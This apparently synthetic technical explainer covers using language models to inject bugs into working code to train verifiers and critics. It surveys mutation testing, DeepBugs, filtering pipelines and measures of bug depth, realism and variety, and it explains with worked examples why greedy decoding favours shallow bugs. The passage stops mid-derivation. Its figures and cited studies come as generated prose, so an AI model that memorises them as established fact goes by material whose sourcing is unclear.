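# Injecting synthetic bugs with language models to train error detectors: why greedy decoding gives superficial errors, and how to get more varied ones

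## Why put bugs into working code, and how is it done?

Bug injection means changing correct code so that it behaves wrongly, and recording what changed. Software engineers have done it for decades to find out how good their tests are. Machine-learning researchers do it to get large numbers of faulty programs, each with its fault marked, for training models that judge code. Language models now make many of these changes, but a model that is simply asked for a bug and always gives its most probable answer tends to produce shallow ones, such as an undefined variable. A model trained to catch those may learn little about harder bugs.

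An error detector is any model trained to judge whether code is wrong. A detector that returns a verdict or a score is a verifier, and one that describes the error in words is a critic. A fixer is a model that repairs a buggy program. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) gives its fixer the task description, the buggy program and the output of the failing tests. This input already shows that a bug exists and often gives a good hint about where it is. A detector has to establish both, and it also has to avoid flagging correct code. A good repair score is therefore at best indirect evidence of how well a model detects errors.

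The demand for detectors comes from the sheer amount of code that models now produce. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained because people could no longer read everything its coding models wrote. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day from outside the company. When it left a comment, the author of the change edited the code in 52.7% of cases. They weigh each possible comment by its expected value:

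$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the finding is right, $S$ the damage avoided if it is, $V$ the cost of someone's time to check it, and $F$ the harm done if it is wrong. The last term matters a lot when people use the detector to review code, since they switch off one that raises too many false alarms. It matters less when the detector only supplies the reward for training a code-writing model, and in that setting Trębacz and colleagues accept false alarms to catch more mistakes. In both cases, the detector must also learn what correct code looks like, so its training data needs correctly labelled examples of both working and broken programs.

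People use tests to check code when good tests exist. But according to *Aletheia* (2026), a study of verifiers for code, self-contained programs that come with tests are scarce even in curated collections of competitive-programming problems, and writing them by hand at scale is impractical. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) also point out in *Honesty Is a Race* that a test can show that a program is wrong but never that it is right.

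Real bugs are common, but few have clean labels. *RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026) searched four established collections of Java bugs for methods that crash with one of seven kinds of runtime exception, each paired with the developer's repair. Of the 3,202 bugs in these collections, 938 crashed with one of those exceptions, but only 170 pairs had a relevant repair that was inside a single method and demonstrably connected to the crash. Null-pointer errors made up 87 of these pairs, and four of the seven exception types had fewer than 15 pairs each. An expert has to do this filtering because a real commit often changes several files and doesn't mark which lines fixed the bug.

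Injection avoids the sifting by starting from working code and adding a fault to it. The fault is wherever the two versions differ, and the fix is the original. Bottman and Oblomkov also use the original to check a detector's claims. If the detector offers an input on which the program supposedly fails, they run both versions on that input and compare the results.

### From mutation testing to DeepBugs

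The technique comes from mutation testing, which grades a set of tests by planting small faults in code and counting how many the tests catch. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard vocabulary. A mutation operator is a fixed rule for altering code, such as replacing *equal* with *not equal*. PIT, a widely used tool for Java, has 29 of these operators. Each altered program is a mutant. A test that fails on a mutant kills it, and a mutant that no test kills stays live. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Mutation testing assumes that small artificial faults are reasonably good substitutes for the ones programmers make.

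Pradel and Sen (2018), in *DeepBugs*, trained a detector on planted faults. They started with 150,000 JavaScript files and assumed that most of the code was correct. For every function call with at least two arguments, their program recorded the names involved as a correct example, then swapped the first two arguments and recorded the result as an incorrect one. A second rule replaced an operator with another chosen at random, turning `i <= length` into `i % length`, for example. A third replaced an operand with another from the same file. The argument rule gave about 1.45 million training examples and the other two about 4.9 million each. Half of each set was correct. For each rule, a small neural network learned to tell correct examples from incorrect ones, mostly from the names. It received each name as a learned vector, with names used in similar ways, such as `length` and `count`, close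 together.

On artificial bugs in files held back from training, the three detectors were right 89% to 95% of the time. Pradel and Sen also ran the detectors on unaltered code, ranked the warnings by confidence and inspected the top 50 from each detector. Of these 150 warnings, 95 pointed to actual bugs, 7 pointed to poor style and 48 were false alarms. One of the bugs was in the web framework Angular.js, where a call to `setTimeout` passed the delay and the callback in the wrong order. So detectors trained only on rule-made bugs could find mistakes that programmers had made by accident. Because Pradel and Sen inspected only the most confident warnings, the trial doesn't show how many bugs the detectors missed.

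DeepBugs never ran any code, so its negative examples were only *likely* to be incorrect. Some were surely still correct, since swapping the arguments of a function that returns the larger of two numbers, for example, doesn't change the result. Its bugs also followed only three patterns, and this narrow range is typical of fixed rules.

Language models are less constrained by that limit. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared them with older tools on 851 real Java bugs. Each tool mutated the repaired version of each program, and the study checked whether at least one mutant failed the tests that the real bug had failed. The best language-model set-up succeeded for 91.1% of the bugs, and Major, the better of the two rule-based tools, for 66.9%. This measures how closely injected bugs behave like real ones under test,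 and no detector was involved. However, only 67% of the language-model mutants compiled on average, against 99.9% of the rule-based ones, so a pipeline built on a language model has to discard many unusable mutants.

### One function and three bugs

One example is a short Python function that merges overlapping intervals. Given [1, 3], [2, 6] and [8, 10], it should return [1, 6] and [8, 10].

```python
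def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function sorts the intervals by starting point and goes through them in order. If an interval starts before or exactly where the last merged one ends, the function extends the merged one. Otherwise it starts a new one. Here are three ways to break the function, each by changing a single line.

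| Bug | Code after the change | Input that exposes it | Correct result | Faulty result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | `max(merged[-1][1], stop)` | `[[1, 3], [2, 6]]` | `[[1, 6]]` | crash (`NameError`) |
| Boundary | `start < merged[-1][1]` | `[[1, 3], [3, 5]]` | `[[1, 5]]` | `[[1, 3], [3, 5]]` |
| Containment | `merged[-1][1] = end` | `[[1, 10], [2, 5]]` | `[[1, 10]]` | `[[1, 5]]` |

Anyone can find the undefined name without knowing what the function is for, because no line gives `stop` a value. But the `<` in the boundary bug is wrong only if the specification requires touching intervals to merge.

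The containment bug, which drops the call to `max()`, can cause a wrong answer only when one interval lies inside another. Even then, a later interval can correct the error. Given [1, 10], [2, 5] and [4, 12], the broken function shortens the first interval to [1, 5], then extends it to [1, 12], which is the right answer.

### How a language model produces a bug

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in code, often a name or an operator. At each step, the model uses the prompt and everything it has produced so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. A rule then picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text.

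Greedy decoding is the simplest such rule, and always takes the most probable token. Suppose a model is rewriting the merge function and has reached the comparison, where it gives `<=` a probability of 60%, `<` 30% and `==` 10%. Greedy decoding will pick `<=` however many times one repeats the request. One can instead draw the token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that `<` turns up in about three runs out of ten.

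Temperature is a number that adjusts those proportions before the draw. Each probability is raised to the power of one divided by the temperature, then all of them are rescaled to add up to one. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the distribution sharpens, and the three operators get roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At 2 it flattens, to about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

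The choice of decoding rule can change what a model appears able to do. In one example, Bottman and Oblomkov took a function that computes a term of an arithmetic progression and changed `n - 1` to `n - 2`. They then tested it on a bug detector they had trained, a model with about three billion parameters. Under greedy decoding, the detector labeled the altered function correct. When they sampled eight answers at random from the same model, three included an input that proved the function wrong.

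### From working code to a labelled pair

Bug injection starts with working code, so the code must be tested first. Choi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks with tests and reference solutions. They removed the 26 tasks whose reference solutions failed the tests and kept the other 1,114.

The injector, the model or program that makes the change, then receives the correct program and an instruction. In the prompt that Choi and colleagues print, the model also gets the problem description and is told to add one or a few subtle bugs. The result must still be valid Python but fail at least one test. The model may not rewrite the code drastically or change the function's signature or imports. The prompt does not specify any kind of bug, so the model chooses.

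Some injectors return the whole altered program, and others return only the change. Of the tools that Wang and colleagues compared, BugFarm has the model rewrite the entire method, which uses nearly 370 tokens per mutant. LLMorpheus blanks out one fragment and has the model fill the gap, which uses about 74. The injector trained in *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) produces a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. The version-control tool git then applies the patch to the file, and a patch that does not fit is discarded.

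Chen and colleagues then run the tests and keep a change only if a test that passed before now fails. They allow up to five attempts per file, the first at temperature 0 and the rest at 1.0, and stop at the first that breaks a test. They also check by hand that the edit is not trivial, since replacing a function's body with `return None` reliably breaks tests too. SWE-smith, a large collection of injected bugs for training repair models, also keeps only changes that make a passing test fail. *WitnessGym* (2026), a framework for building benchmarks out of injected bugs, places bugs only in parts of a project that existing tests reach, rebuilds the project, and keeps the bugs that a known input exposes. This produced 1,300 cases from real Java projects.

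Many injected bugs stop the code from compiling, so no test can run. Wang and colleagues examined 384 mutants from GPT models that would not compile. Of these, 27.3% called a method that does not exist, and 22.9% broke the code's structure, for instance by leaving a bracket unmatched. Another 11.2% used an unknown variable, which is the undefined-name bug in the merge function.

Java's compiler rejects that bug, so it never reaches a data set. Python starts the program anyway and crashes only when it reaches the bad line. A test then fails, and the pipeline counts the bug as usable unless it has a rule against such crashes. BugSourceBench, the benchmark of Choi and colleagues, has such a rule and discards `NameError` failures.

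Duplicates go next. With the stronger models, between 4% and 8% of the mutants that Wang and colleagues collected were copies of the original code or of one another, and with CodeLlama-13b, a small open model, 37% were. Finding them takes only a comparison of texts. If $A$ is the set of everything the injector produced, $C$ the part that compiles, $D$ the duplicates within $C$ and $E$ the mutants that differ in text but not in behaviour, then the useful ones are

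$$C - D - E.$$

At the average rates for language models, about 670 of 1,000 attempts compile, and about 580 remain once duplicates are removed. The set $E$ is the one that causes problems.

The last step is to store the pair in a form that suits its use. Training a verifier requires programs labelled correct or incorrect. Bottman and Oblomkov used short Python functions from the MBPP collection, half of them untouched reference solutions and half mutants that differ from the reference in one place and fail a hidden test. Training a critic also requires a description of the bug. For repair data sets, *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) lists three components of a stored bug: the faulty code, a plain-language description of its symptoms, and tests that can confirm a fix. A language model usually writes the description from the output of the failing tests, and sometimes also from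 the change itself.

Recording where each bug came from also makes it easier to avoid testing a detector on a real bug after training it on imitations of that bug. Eslamloo and Roy generated 4,275 new pairs by showing a model real bugs as examples, and recorded which real bugs they used for each pair. When they allowed overlap between the bugs imitated in training and those in the test, one of their detectors scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the overlap removed, the detectors they trained scored between about 0.55 and 0.64.

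### Edits that change nothing, and tests that miss bugs

Some edits change a program's text but not its behaviour. For example, if the two arguments of `max()` in the merge function are swapped, as DeepBugs would do, the function still returns the same answer for every list of whole-number intervals. Such an edit is called an equivalent mutant. It is a nuisance in mutation testing because no test can detect it, and it is worse in a detector's training data, where a correct program gets labelled "buggy" and the detector learns to raise false alarms.

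No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so no filter can remove all equivalent mutants and keep everything else. Shu and colleagues cite estimates that 4% to 39% of all mutants are equivalent. For mutants generated by language models, Wang and colleagues found rates between 3% and 6% for nearly every set-up and 10.6% for the weakest model. To measure this, they sampled 1,437 mutants from both kinds of tool. Tests killed 860, and two people independently checked the remaining 577 by hand, which took each of them about thirteen hours.

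Models can take over some of that reading. Shu and colleagues tried 13 language models on nearly 4,400 pairs of programs in Java and C. The best results came from small code models that they had fine-tuned for the task, and models that were only prompted did worse. These classifiers still make errors, so they remove some of the bad labels but not all.

Most injection pipelines avoid the question by keeping only mutants that fail a test. This removes all equivalent mutants, which cannot fail a test, but it also removes the many real bugs that the tests miss. In nine of the eleven language-model set-ups that Wang and colleagues tried, between 21% and 30% of the mutants passed every test. They sampled about 95 of these survivors from each set-up and worked out why each had survived. Their counts add up to 1,042 survivors, of which 131 were equivalent. The other seven in eight had changed what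 the program does. Most often, the tests had never executed the altered line. In other cases, the line had run but made no difference on that particular input, or had made a difference that no test checked.

The losses are unlikely to be random, because even a poor test will catch a bug that causes a failure on almost any input, but it will miss one that needs a special input. Suppose the only test for the merge function is the example from its description, [1, 3], [2, 6] and [8, 10]. The version with the undefined name crashes on this test, so it enters the data set. The versions with the boundary bug and the containment bug return the right answer, so the pipeline discards them as edits that changed nothing. Keeping them requires two more tests, one with intervals that touch and one with an interval inside another.

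## What makes a bug superficial, and how is variety measured?

A bug is superficial if someone can find it without understanding what the program is meant to do. A bug's depth is how much someone has to understand to find it. Realism and variety are easy to confuse with depth. Realism is whether programmers, or the models that now write code, make such mistakes in practice. Variety is how many kinds of bug a set contains and how evenly the bugs are spread across those kinds.

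A set of bugs can have one of these properties without the others. The containment bug, repeated in a thousand similar functions, would be fairly deep but not varied. A mix of undefined names, missing imports and calls to nonexistent methods would be varied but shallow. Typos are realistic but mostly shallow.

Even careful studies confuse a bug's depth with its realism. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) asked practitioners to rate the kinds of mistake that models make. They rated syntax errors and "silly mistakes" lowest for complexity, and misread tasks and missing corner cases highest. But the "complexity" score came from asking how likely a developer was to make such a mistake, which measures realism rather than depth.

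### Ranking bugs by what catches them

Each of the three bugs in the merge function changes a single line, so the size of the edit doesn't explain why some are harder to see than others. It is more useful to rank bugs by the easiest method that catches them. The table adds two more bugs to fill the gaps in this ranking.

| Cheapest means | Example in the merge function |
|---|---|
| Parser | no colon after `else` |
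| Name or type checker | `stop` in place of `end` |
| Almost any test | `min()` in place of `max()` |
| A boundary test | `<` in place of `<=` |
| Reasoning about intent | `end` in place of `max(merged[-1][1], end)` |

The parser rejects the missing colon before the program starts. A name checker finds `stop` in a fraction of a second. The code with `min()` is well formed, but the example in the function's description exposes the bug, because [1, 3] and [2, 6] come out as [1, 3]. The boundary bug passes that example, but a tester who routinely tries touching intervals will catch it. To find the containment bug, someone has to notice that sorting intervals by their starts doesn't also sort them by their ends.

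Which of the last two bugs is harder to find depends on whether the reader has the specification. A reader who has it can find the boundary bug by comparing one symbol in the code with one sentence in the specification. Nobody can find that bug without the specification, but the containment bug is wrong under any sensible reading of "merge".

A detector gains little from learning to spot undefined variables, because a name checker already catches them. Each such example also takes the place of one that would have required reading the specification.

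### Measures of difficulty

Researchers usually measure how hard a bug is to trigger, repair or detect, rather than depth itself, but any of these difficulties can be high for a superficial bug or low for a deep one.

The oldest measure is the share of tests that a bug causes to fail. Offutt and Hayes (1995), in *A Semantic Model of Program Faults*, distinguish a fault's syntactic size, the fewest tokens or statements one must change to correct it, from its semantic size, the share of possible inputs for which the program gives the wrong output. Writing minus for plus inside a loop is a tiny edit that can make every output wrong, while computing the mean instead of the median is a large edit that gives the same answer for many lists. Since nobody can try every input, Offutt and Hayes estimate semantic size from test cases. Of 55 faults inserted by hand in C++ programs, 15 caused at least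 80% of the tests to fail, 14 caused between 20% and 52% to fail, and 26 caused 10% or fewer to fail. Offutt and Hayes thought the 15 were "close to useless" for experiments, though they admitted that this was intuition.

For the merge function, we can count the inputs on which each bug causes a failure. There are 2,025 ordered pairs of intervals whose ends are different whole numbers from 1 to 10. The undefined name crashes on 79% of these pairs, the containment bug gives a wrong answer on 21%, and the boundary bug on 12%. If the ends run from 1 to 100 instead, the figures become 68%, 32% and 1.3%. By this measure, the boundary bug becomes about nine times smaller, although the code is the same.

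The choice of inputs is not the only problem. Suppose an injector adds this line to the top of the function:

```python
    if len(intervals) == 17: return []
```

A bug can make hardly any tests fail and still be obvious to anyone who reads the code. The share of tests that fail measures how often the bug affects the program's behavior, which matters a lot in testing but less when a model looks for bugs by reading the code.

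Recent work usually measures a bug's difficulty by solve rate, the share of repair attempts that succeed. Solve rate depends heavily on which model attempts the repair. Chen and colleagues gave one set of injected bugs to several models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired 80% of them while GPT-5.4-mini repaired 36%. The choice of model can even change which of two sets looks harder. Sonwane and colleagues compared bugs that an agent planted deliberately with bugs that it caused by accident while adding features. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54.6% of the deliberate bugs and 41.4% of the accidental ones, but GPT-4o solved 13.4% of the deliberate bugs and 18.5% of the accidental ones. The model also works from a written description of the problem, so a vague description will make a bug look harder than it is.

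For training detectors, the most relevant measure of difficulty is the miss rate, the share of bugs that a detector passes as correct, but it means little without the false-alarm rate. Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, trained three small code models on real Java bugs and tested them on injected ones. Some of the injected bugs came from μBERT, a tool that hides a piece of the code and has a language model fill the gap. One of the detectors, CodeBERT, missed 64% of these, while another, NatGen, missed 39%. NatGen wasn't the better detector, though. It missed fewer bugs because it labeled more code as buggy, whether or not it was, and its overall accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing.

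Bugs that a detector often misses can still be superficial. Ibrahimzada and colleagues' injector, BugFarm, is designed to edit the statements that a detector's underlying model attends to least. In their showcase example, it sets an object to `null` and then returns `null` at the end of the method. The detector they tested missed this bug, although almost any test that calls the method would expose it.

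The numbers of files and lines changed are the easiest measures to compute, and probably the least informative. In Sonwane and colleagues' data, the changes that introduce bugs by accident add about 440 lines on average, while the deliberate ones add roughly 20. More than half of the added lines in the accidental changes are documentation, and about half of the files involved are new. Much of the remaining code presumably belongs to the feature being added and works as intended, so the bug itself may still be one wrong line.

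### Measures of realism

Undefined names seem to be rare among the bugs that maintainers fix. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected bugs that were present in 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed during the next 18 months. A language model sorted 2,444 of them by type and by what triggers them. Errors in resolving names or scopes made up 0.7%. Another 2.1% were missing initial values or defaults, a type that includes variables read before they are set. Only 4.3% of all the sorted bugs appeared in ordinary use, and 74.3% needed a specific input. Most of the others needed a particular environment, timing or load.

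These figures cover only bugs that survived long enough to enter a project's history. Programmers surely mistype names often and correct them within seconds. A detector that checks a model's first draft, before anyone has run the code, could therefore encounter undefined names at a higher rate than 0.7%.

An injected bug can resemble a real one in its text or in its behaviour. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, checked whether the two go together, using 592 real Java bugs and the mutants of four tools. For behaviour they used the Ochiai coefficient. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the sets of tests that two faulty programs fail, it is

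$$\frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{\sqrt{|F_1| \, |F_2|}}$$

If a real bug fails two tests and a mutant fails the same two plus one more, the coefficient is $2/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.82. A value of 1 means they fail exactly the same tests. Among the mutants closest to the real bugs in behaviour, the correlation between this coefficient and textual similarity was below 0.1. The mutants that looked most like the real bug scored 0.42 on average, and randomly chosen ones scored 0.41. Injected bugs that look like real ones therefore can't be assumed to behave like them. Offutt and Hayes had proposed a looser standard that ignores the text, under which a set of planted faults is realistic if its semantic sizes are distributed like those of real faults.

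People can also judge injected bugs directly. Chen and colleagues showed three software engineers an injected bug next to a real one from the same context and asked which they would be more likely to meet in practice. The majority chose the injected bug in 55.9% of cases for one version of the injector and 61.2% for the other. If injected bugs were indistinguishable from real ones, the rate should be 50%. Higher rates mean the engineers found the injected bugs more plausible than the real ones, so the preference rate measures plausibility, and only loosely realism.

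A low solve rate does not show that a bug is realistic. All four fixers that Chen and colleagues tried solved a larger share of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used public benchmark, than of any injected set, though some of that gap may come from models having seen the published fixes in training.

### Measures of variety

The simplest measure of variety is the share of patches that are unique, ignoring formatting. When Chen and colleagues sampled 200 attempts for each of 50 files, 88% of the usable patches were unique. But patches with different text can contain much the same mistake. In comparisons between bugs from BugFarm and bugs from LEAM, a rival tool, only 7.6% of pairs matched exactly. Yet the same pairs averaged 0.7 on CodeBLEU, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that compares code structure and data flow as well as text.

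Embedding similarity is meant to compare texts by content rather than exact wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content get similar numbers. This measure can miss small but important differences between bugs, because replacing `<=` with `<` barely changes a file's embedding, however much it changes the behaviour. Paina and colleagues use embeddings, together with several other similarity scores, only to rule out pairs of bug reports that are plainly about different bugs. In their validation, this cut 17,177 pairs to about 460, and a language model then had to pick out the 67 that described the same bug.

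*Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) uses subsumption to compare how mutants behave. One mutant subsumes another if every test that kills the first also kills the second. In the merge function, any input that exposes the boundary bug or the containment bug also crashes the version with the undefined name. Both bugs subsume the undefined name, so it adds nothing for a tester who has caught either one. Neither of those two bugs subsumes the other, so they count as different. Subsumption is a good measure of variety, but it needs a strong test suite.

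Chen and colleagues instead sort the bugs into types and compute bug-type entropy. If $p_k$ is the share of bugs that belong to type $k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose ten bugs split 6, 2, 1 and 1 over four types. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which contribute about 0.442, 0.464, 0.332 and 0.332 bits to the entropy, for a total of 1.57 bits. An even split over the four types would give 2 bits, and ten bugs of one type would give 0.

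Small samples make entropy look lower than it is. A sample of $n$ bugs can contain at most $n$ types, so its entropy can't exceed $\log_2 n$. For example, an injector that chooses evenly among four types has a true entropy of 2 bits. Two bugs drawn from it have different types with probability 3/4, which gives an estimate of 1 bit, and the same type otherwise, which gives 0, so the average estimate is 0.75 bits. With larger samples, the shortfall is roughly $(K-1)/(2n \ln 2)$ bits for $K$ types, or about 0.2 bits for ten bugs and four types.

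This matters when reading published figures. With the same model, files and temperature, Chen and colleagues measured 0.583 bits from 5 attempts per file and 2.063 bits from 200. Only about half of the attempts gave usable bugs, so 5 attempts left two or three bugs per file, and two bugs can't give more than 1 bit. Part of the rise therefore comes from the higher maximum that a larger sample allows, and isn't evidence that the injector's output became more varied. Comparisons between temperatures have the same problem if one setting leaves fewer usable bugs than another.

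Entropy also depends on how the bug types are defined, and a language model often defines them. Sonwane and colleagues had a model summarise bugs from several data sets and condense the summaries into ten types, then had a model assign each bug to one type. Off-by-one comparisons and inverted conditions share the type "logic/conditional bug", while missing names and imports have their own type. The boundary bug and the containment bug would probably both count as logic bugs, so a set with one of each would have an entropy of 0. Replacing the containment bug with an undefined name would raise the entropy to 1 bit, even though the set would be more superficial.

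Finer types help only up to a point. Paina and colleagues used 33 types and had GPT-5.6 Luna search the same projects for bugs ten times. Within the median type, the model's runs overlapped with one another 6.3 times as much as with the bugs that maintainers had fixed. The model kept finding the same bugs within each type. The experiment tested bug finding, but an injector could repeat itself in the same way, and the entropy of its bug types wouldn't reveal it.

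Since entropy ignores which types occur, Paina and colleagues compare two sets with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions over types and $M$ is their average, the distance is

$$\sqrt{H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(P) + H(Q)\right)}$$

The measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no bug types. When it is used to compare synthetic bugs with real ones, it tests realism as much as variety.

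A dataset can be varied overall even if there is little variety within each file. For example, an injector might always put a boundary bug in the first of four files, a missing import in the second, a wrong argument in the third and a stale cache in the fourth. With equal numbers of bugs from each file, the dataset has an entropy of 2 bits, but the entropy within every file is 0, and asking for more bugs from the same files adds no variety. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by computing entropy for each file separately and then averaging. Within-file variety matters most when tested code is scarce, because it limits how many different examples each program can provide. BugFarm reached this limit early. When Ibrahimzada and colleagues restricted its edits to a tenth of each method's statements and asked for more than three bugs per method, the results were almost identical.

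## Why does greedy decoding produce superficial bugs?

By definition, greedy decoding produces the same bug every time the injector gets the same prompt. It is less certain that this bug will be superficial, because the model's training, the prompt and the code all affect which bug is most probable.

### One prompt, one bug

Since repeating a prompt adds nothing, variety has to come from different prompts. The fill-in-the-gap tool in *LLMorpheus* (2024) makes a separate prompt for each fragment of a file and requests three replacements per prompt. With the open model CodeLlama-34b-Instruct at temperature 0, it produced 6,712 mutants from 13 JavaScript packages. When the prompt asked for only one replacement, the total fell to 2,333.

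In practice, a model can give different outputs at temperature 0. Tiny numerical differences between runs can tip a near tie between two tokens, and one different token can change everything after it. Across five runs of LLMorpheus at temperature 0, between 89% and 99% of each package's mutants appeared every time. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (Er, İlhan and Kuran, 2025) found more variation with GPT-4, although it measured only repair, despite its title. At temperature 0, GPT-4's repairs of one faulty search program had an average text similarity of 0.40, where 1 means identical. Chen and colleagues also got some variety from ten attempts per file at temperature 0, with an average bug-type entropy of 0.527 bits. Nobody can control this variety, though, and it can disappear when the hardware or software changes.

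### How one familiar bug beats a hundred rare ones

Some bugs are so familiar that a model puts a lot of probability on one exact way of writing them. Subtle bugs usually depend on the details of the program, and there are many possible ones, so each gets little probability even if together they get most of it.

Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to one shallow bug and 0.7% to each of a hundred subtle bugs. The subtle bugs have a combined probability of 70%, but greedy decoding returns the shallow bug every time because each subtle bug is much less likely on its own.

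Now suppose that we draw bugs at random instead. At temperature $T$, the shallow bug's share of the draws is

$$\frac{0.3^{1/T}}{0.3^{1/T} + 100 \times 0.007^{1/T}}$$

This is 30% at temperature 1, 68% at 0.7 and 95% at 0.5, so a moderately low temperature can remove most of the benefit of sampling.

Greedy decoding can pick the shallow bug even if its probability is far below 30%. If the shallow bug had a probability of 1% and 198 subtle bugs had 0.5% each, greedy decoding would pick the shallow bug every time, even though the subtle bugs would have 99% of the total probability.

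The same arithmetic can favour a deeper bug. Off-by-one comparisons are a textbook bug, so the most probable way to break the merge function may be to replace `<=` with `<`. Greedy decoding would then produce this boundary bug every time, even though finding it takes some understanding of the specification. Greedy decoding favours familiar bugs, so it produces a superficial bug when the most familiar one for a piece of code is superficial.

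### Choosing one token at a time

The calculation above assumes the model picks from a list of 101 finished programs. A real decoder picks one token at a time and applies the temperature at every step, which can reverse the result.

Suppose the shallow bug deletes `merged = []`, the first line in the body of the merge function, while all hundred subtle bugs keep that line and change something later. At the first choice, the model now has a 70% probability of copying the line and a 30% probability of skipping it. Greedy decoding copies it, so it can't produce the shallow bug. The table gives the shallow bug's share of the outputs in both situations.

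| Temperature | All 101 programs part ways at the same token | Only the shallow bug departs at the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 68% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 16% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |

In the bottom right cell, greedy decoding returns a program with a probability of 0.7% even though another has a probability of 30%. So it doesn't always find the most probable output, but it still returns the same program on every request.

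The middle column better describes an injector that names its bug before it writes any code, because those few words determine which bug it injects. The main prompt in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026), for example, tells the model to plan a small change and then write the altered function. An injector that starts rewriting the code straight away is closer to the right-hand column, where the choice of bug depends on the order of the lines as well as on how familiar each bug is.

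### How a name ends up undefined

An injector that rewrites a whole function spends nearly all of its output copying. This suggests an explanation for undefined variables, though nobody seems to have measured it directly. Suppose that the model is copying the merge function and writes `stop` instead of `end` in the line that starts the loop. It then goes back to copying:

```python
    for start, stop in sorted(intervals):
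        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
```

The original uses `end` twice more, and so does the copy, but the copy no longer defines it. The function therefore crashes on any non-empty list, which is a shallow bug. To avoid the crash, the model would have to depart from the original in those two places as well, which would make the function correct.

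Deleting a line can have the same effect. If the model leaves out `merged = []` and copies the rest, every later use of `merged` refers to an undefined variable.

Some deeper bugs need several changes that fit together. For example, an injector could store each merged interval as a start and a length, and make a mistake only when one interval lies inside another. This would take changes to at least four lines: the comparison, the update, the `append` call and the final `return`. Suppose that at each line the model gives an 80% probability to copying the original and 20% to the necessary change. If the four choices were independent, random sampling would make all four changes about once in 600 attempts, while greedy decoding would never make even the first. Each change probably makes the next one more likely, because the model takes into account what it has already written, but the first change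 still needs a trigger, such as a plan written beforehand.

A model that copies most of the original code can still introduce some deep bugs. The containment bug requires only one change, writing `end` where the original calls `max()`. Copying therefore explains undefined names and the shortage of bugs that span several lines, but not why a model would produce an undefined name rather than a deep one-line bug.

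Copying also makes it hard for greedy decoding to produce any bug. Suppose a model is certain to insert one bug and is equally likely to put it in any of ten places. The chance of a change is 1 in 10 at the first place, so greedy decoding copies the original. The chance then rises to 1 in 9 at the second place, which is still too low, and doesn't reach 1 in 2 until the ninth. Greedy decoding makes an earlier change only where the model gives that change a higher probability than copying, which is most likely with a familiar bug.

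There is some evidence that copying dominates. For *DeepDebug* (2021), Drain, Clement and colleagues collected 1.1 million methods that programmers had edited in commits labelled as fixes, and trained a model on the reversed edits so that it learned to insert bugs. On held-out edits, the model's loss was 0.155 bits. If this is an average per token, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 90%. They note that losses for edits were about a fifth of those usually reported for writing Python from scratch. *FixEval* (2022) gives similar evidence for repair. Changing the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 made little difference to the results, and the suggested reason is that a repaired program is mostly a copy of the faulty one, so the model stays confident.

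The bugs that Drain and colleagues generated also fit the copying account. Their model often referred to member variables (variables that belong to an object) that did not exist. It also produced too many bugs that resembled half-finished renamings, and many superficial changes to formatting and local names. However, they generated these bugs by random sampling, so undefined names can appear without greedy decoding. Missing context was part of the problem, since the model invented fewer variables when it could see more of the file. The training data may have contributed too. When a programmer renames something throughout a project, a model that sees only one of the edited methods learns to rename things in isolation.

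### Models that are narrow before decoding starts

Developers usually finish a chat model with preference training, which makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rated highly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this acts much like a low temperature. Their argument starts from typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar text. They tested for it with 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An answer counts as more typical if a base model, which has had none of this later training, gives it a higher probability.

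Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer $y$ as its true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the base model's probability for the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Preference training maximises this reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model. Among answers of equal true quality, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

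$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

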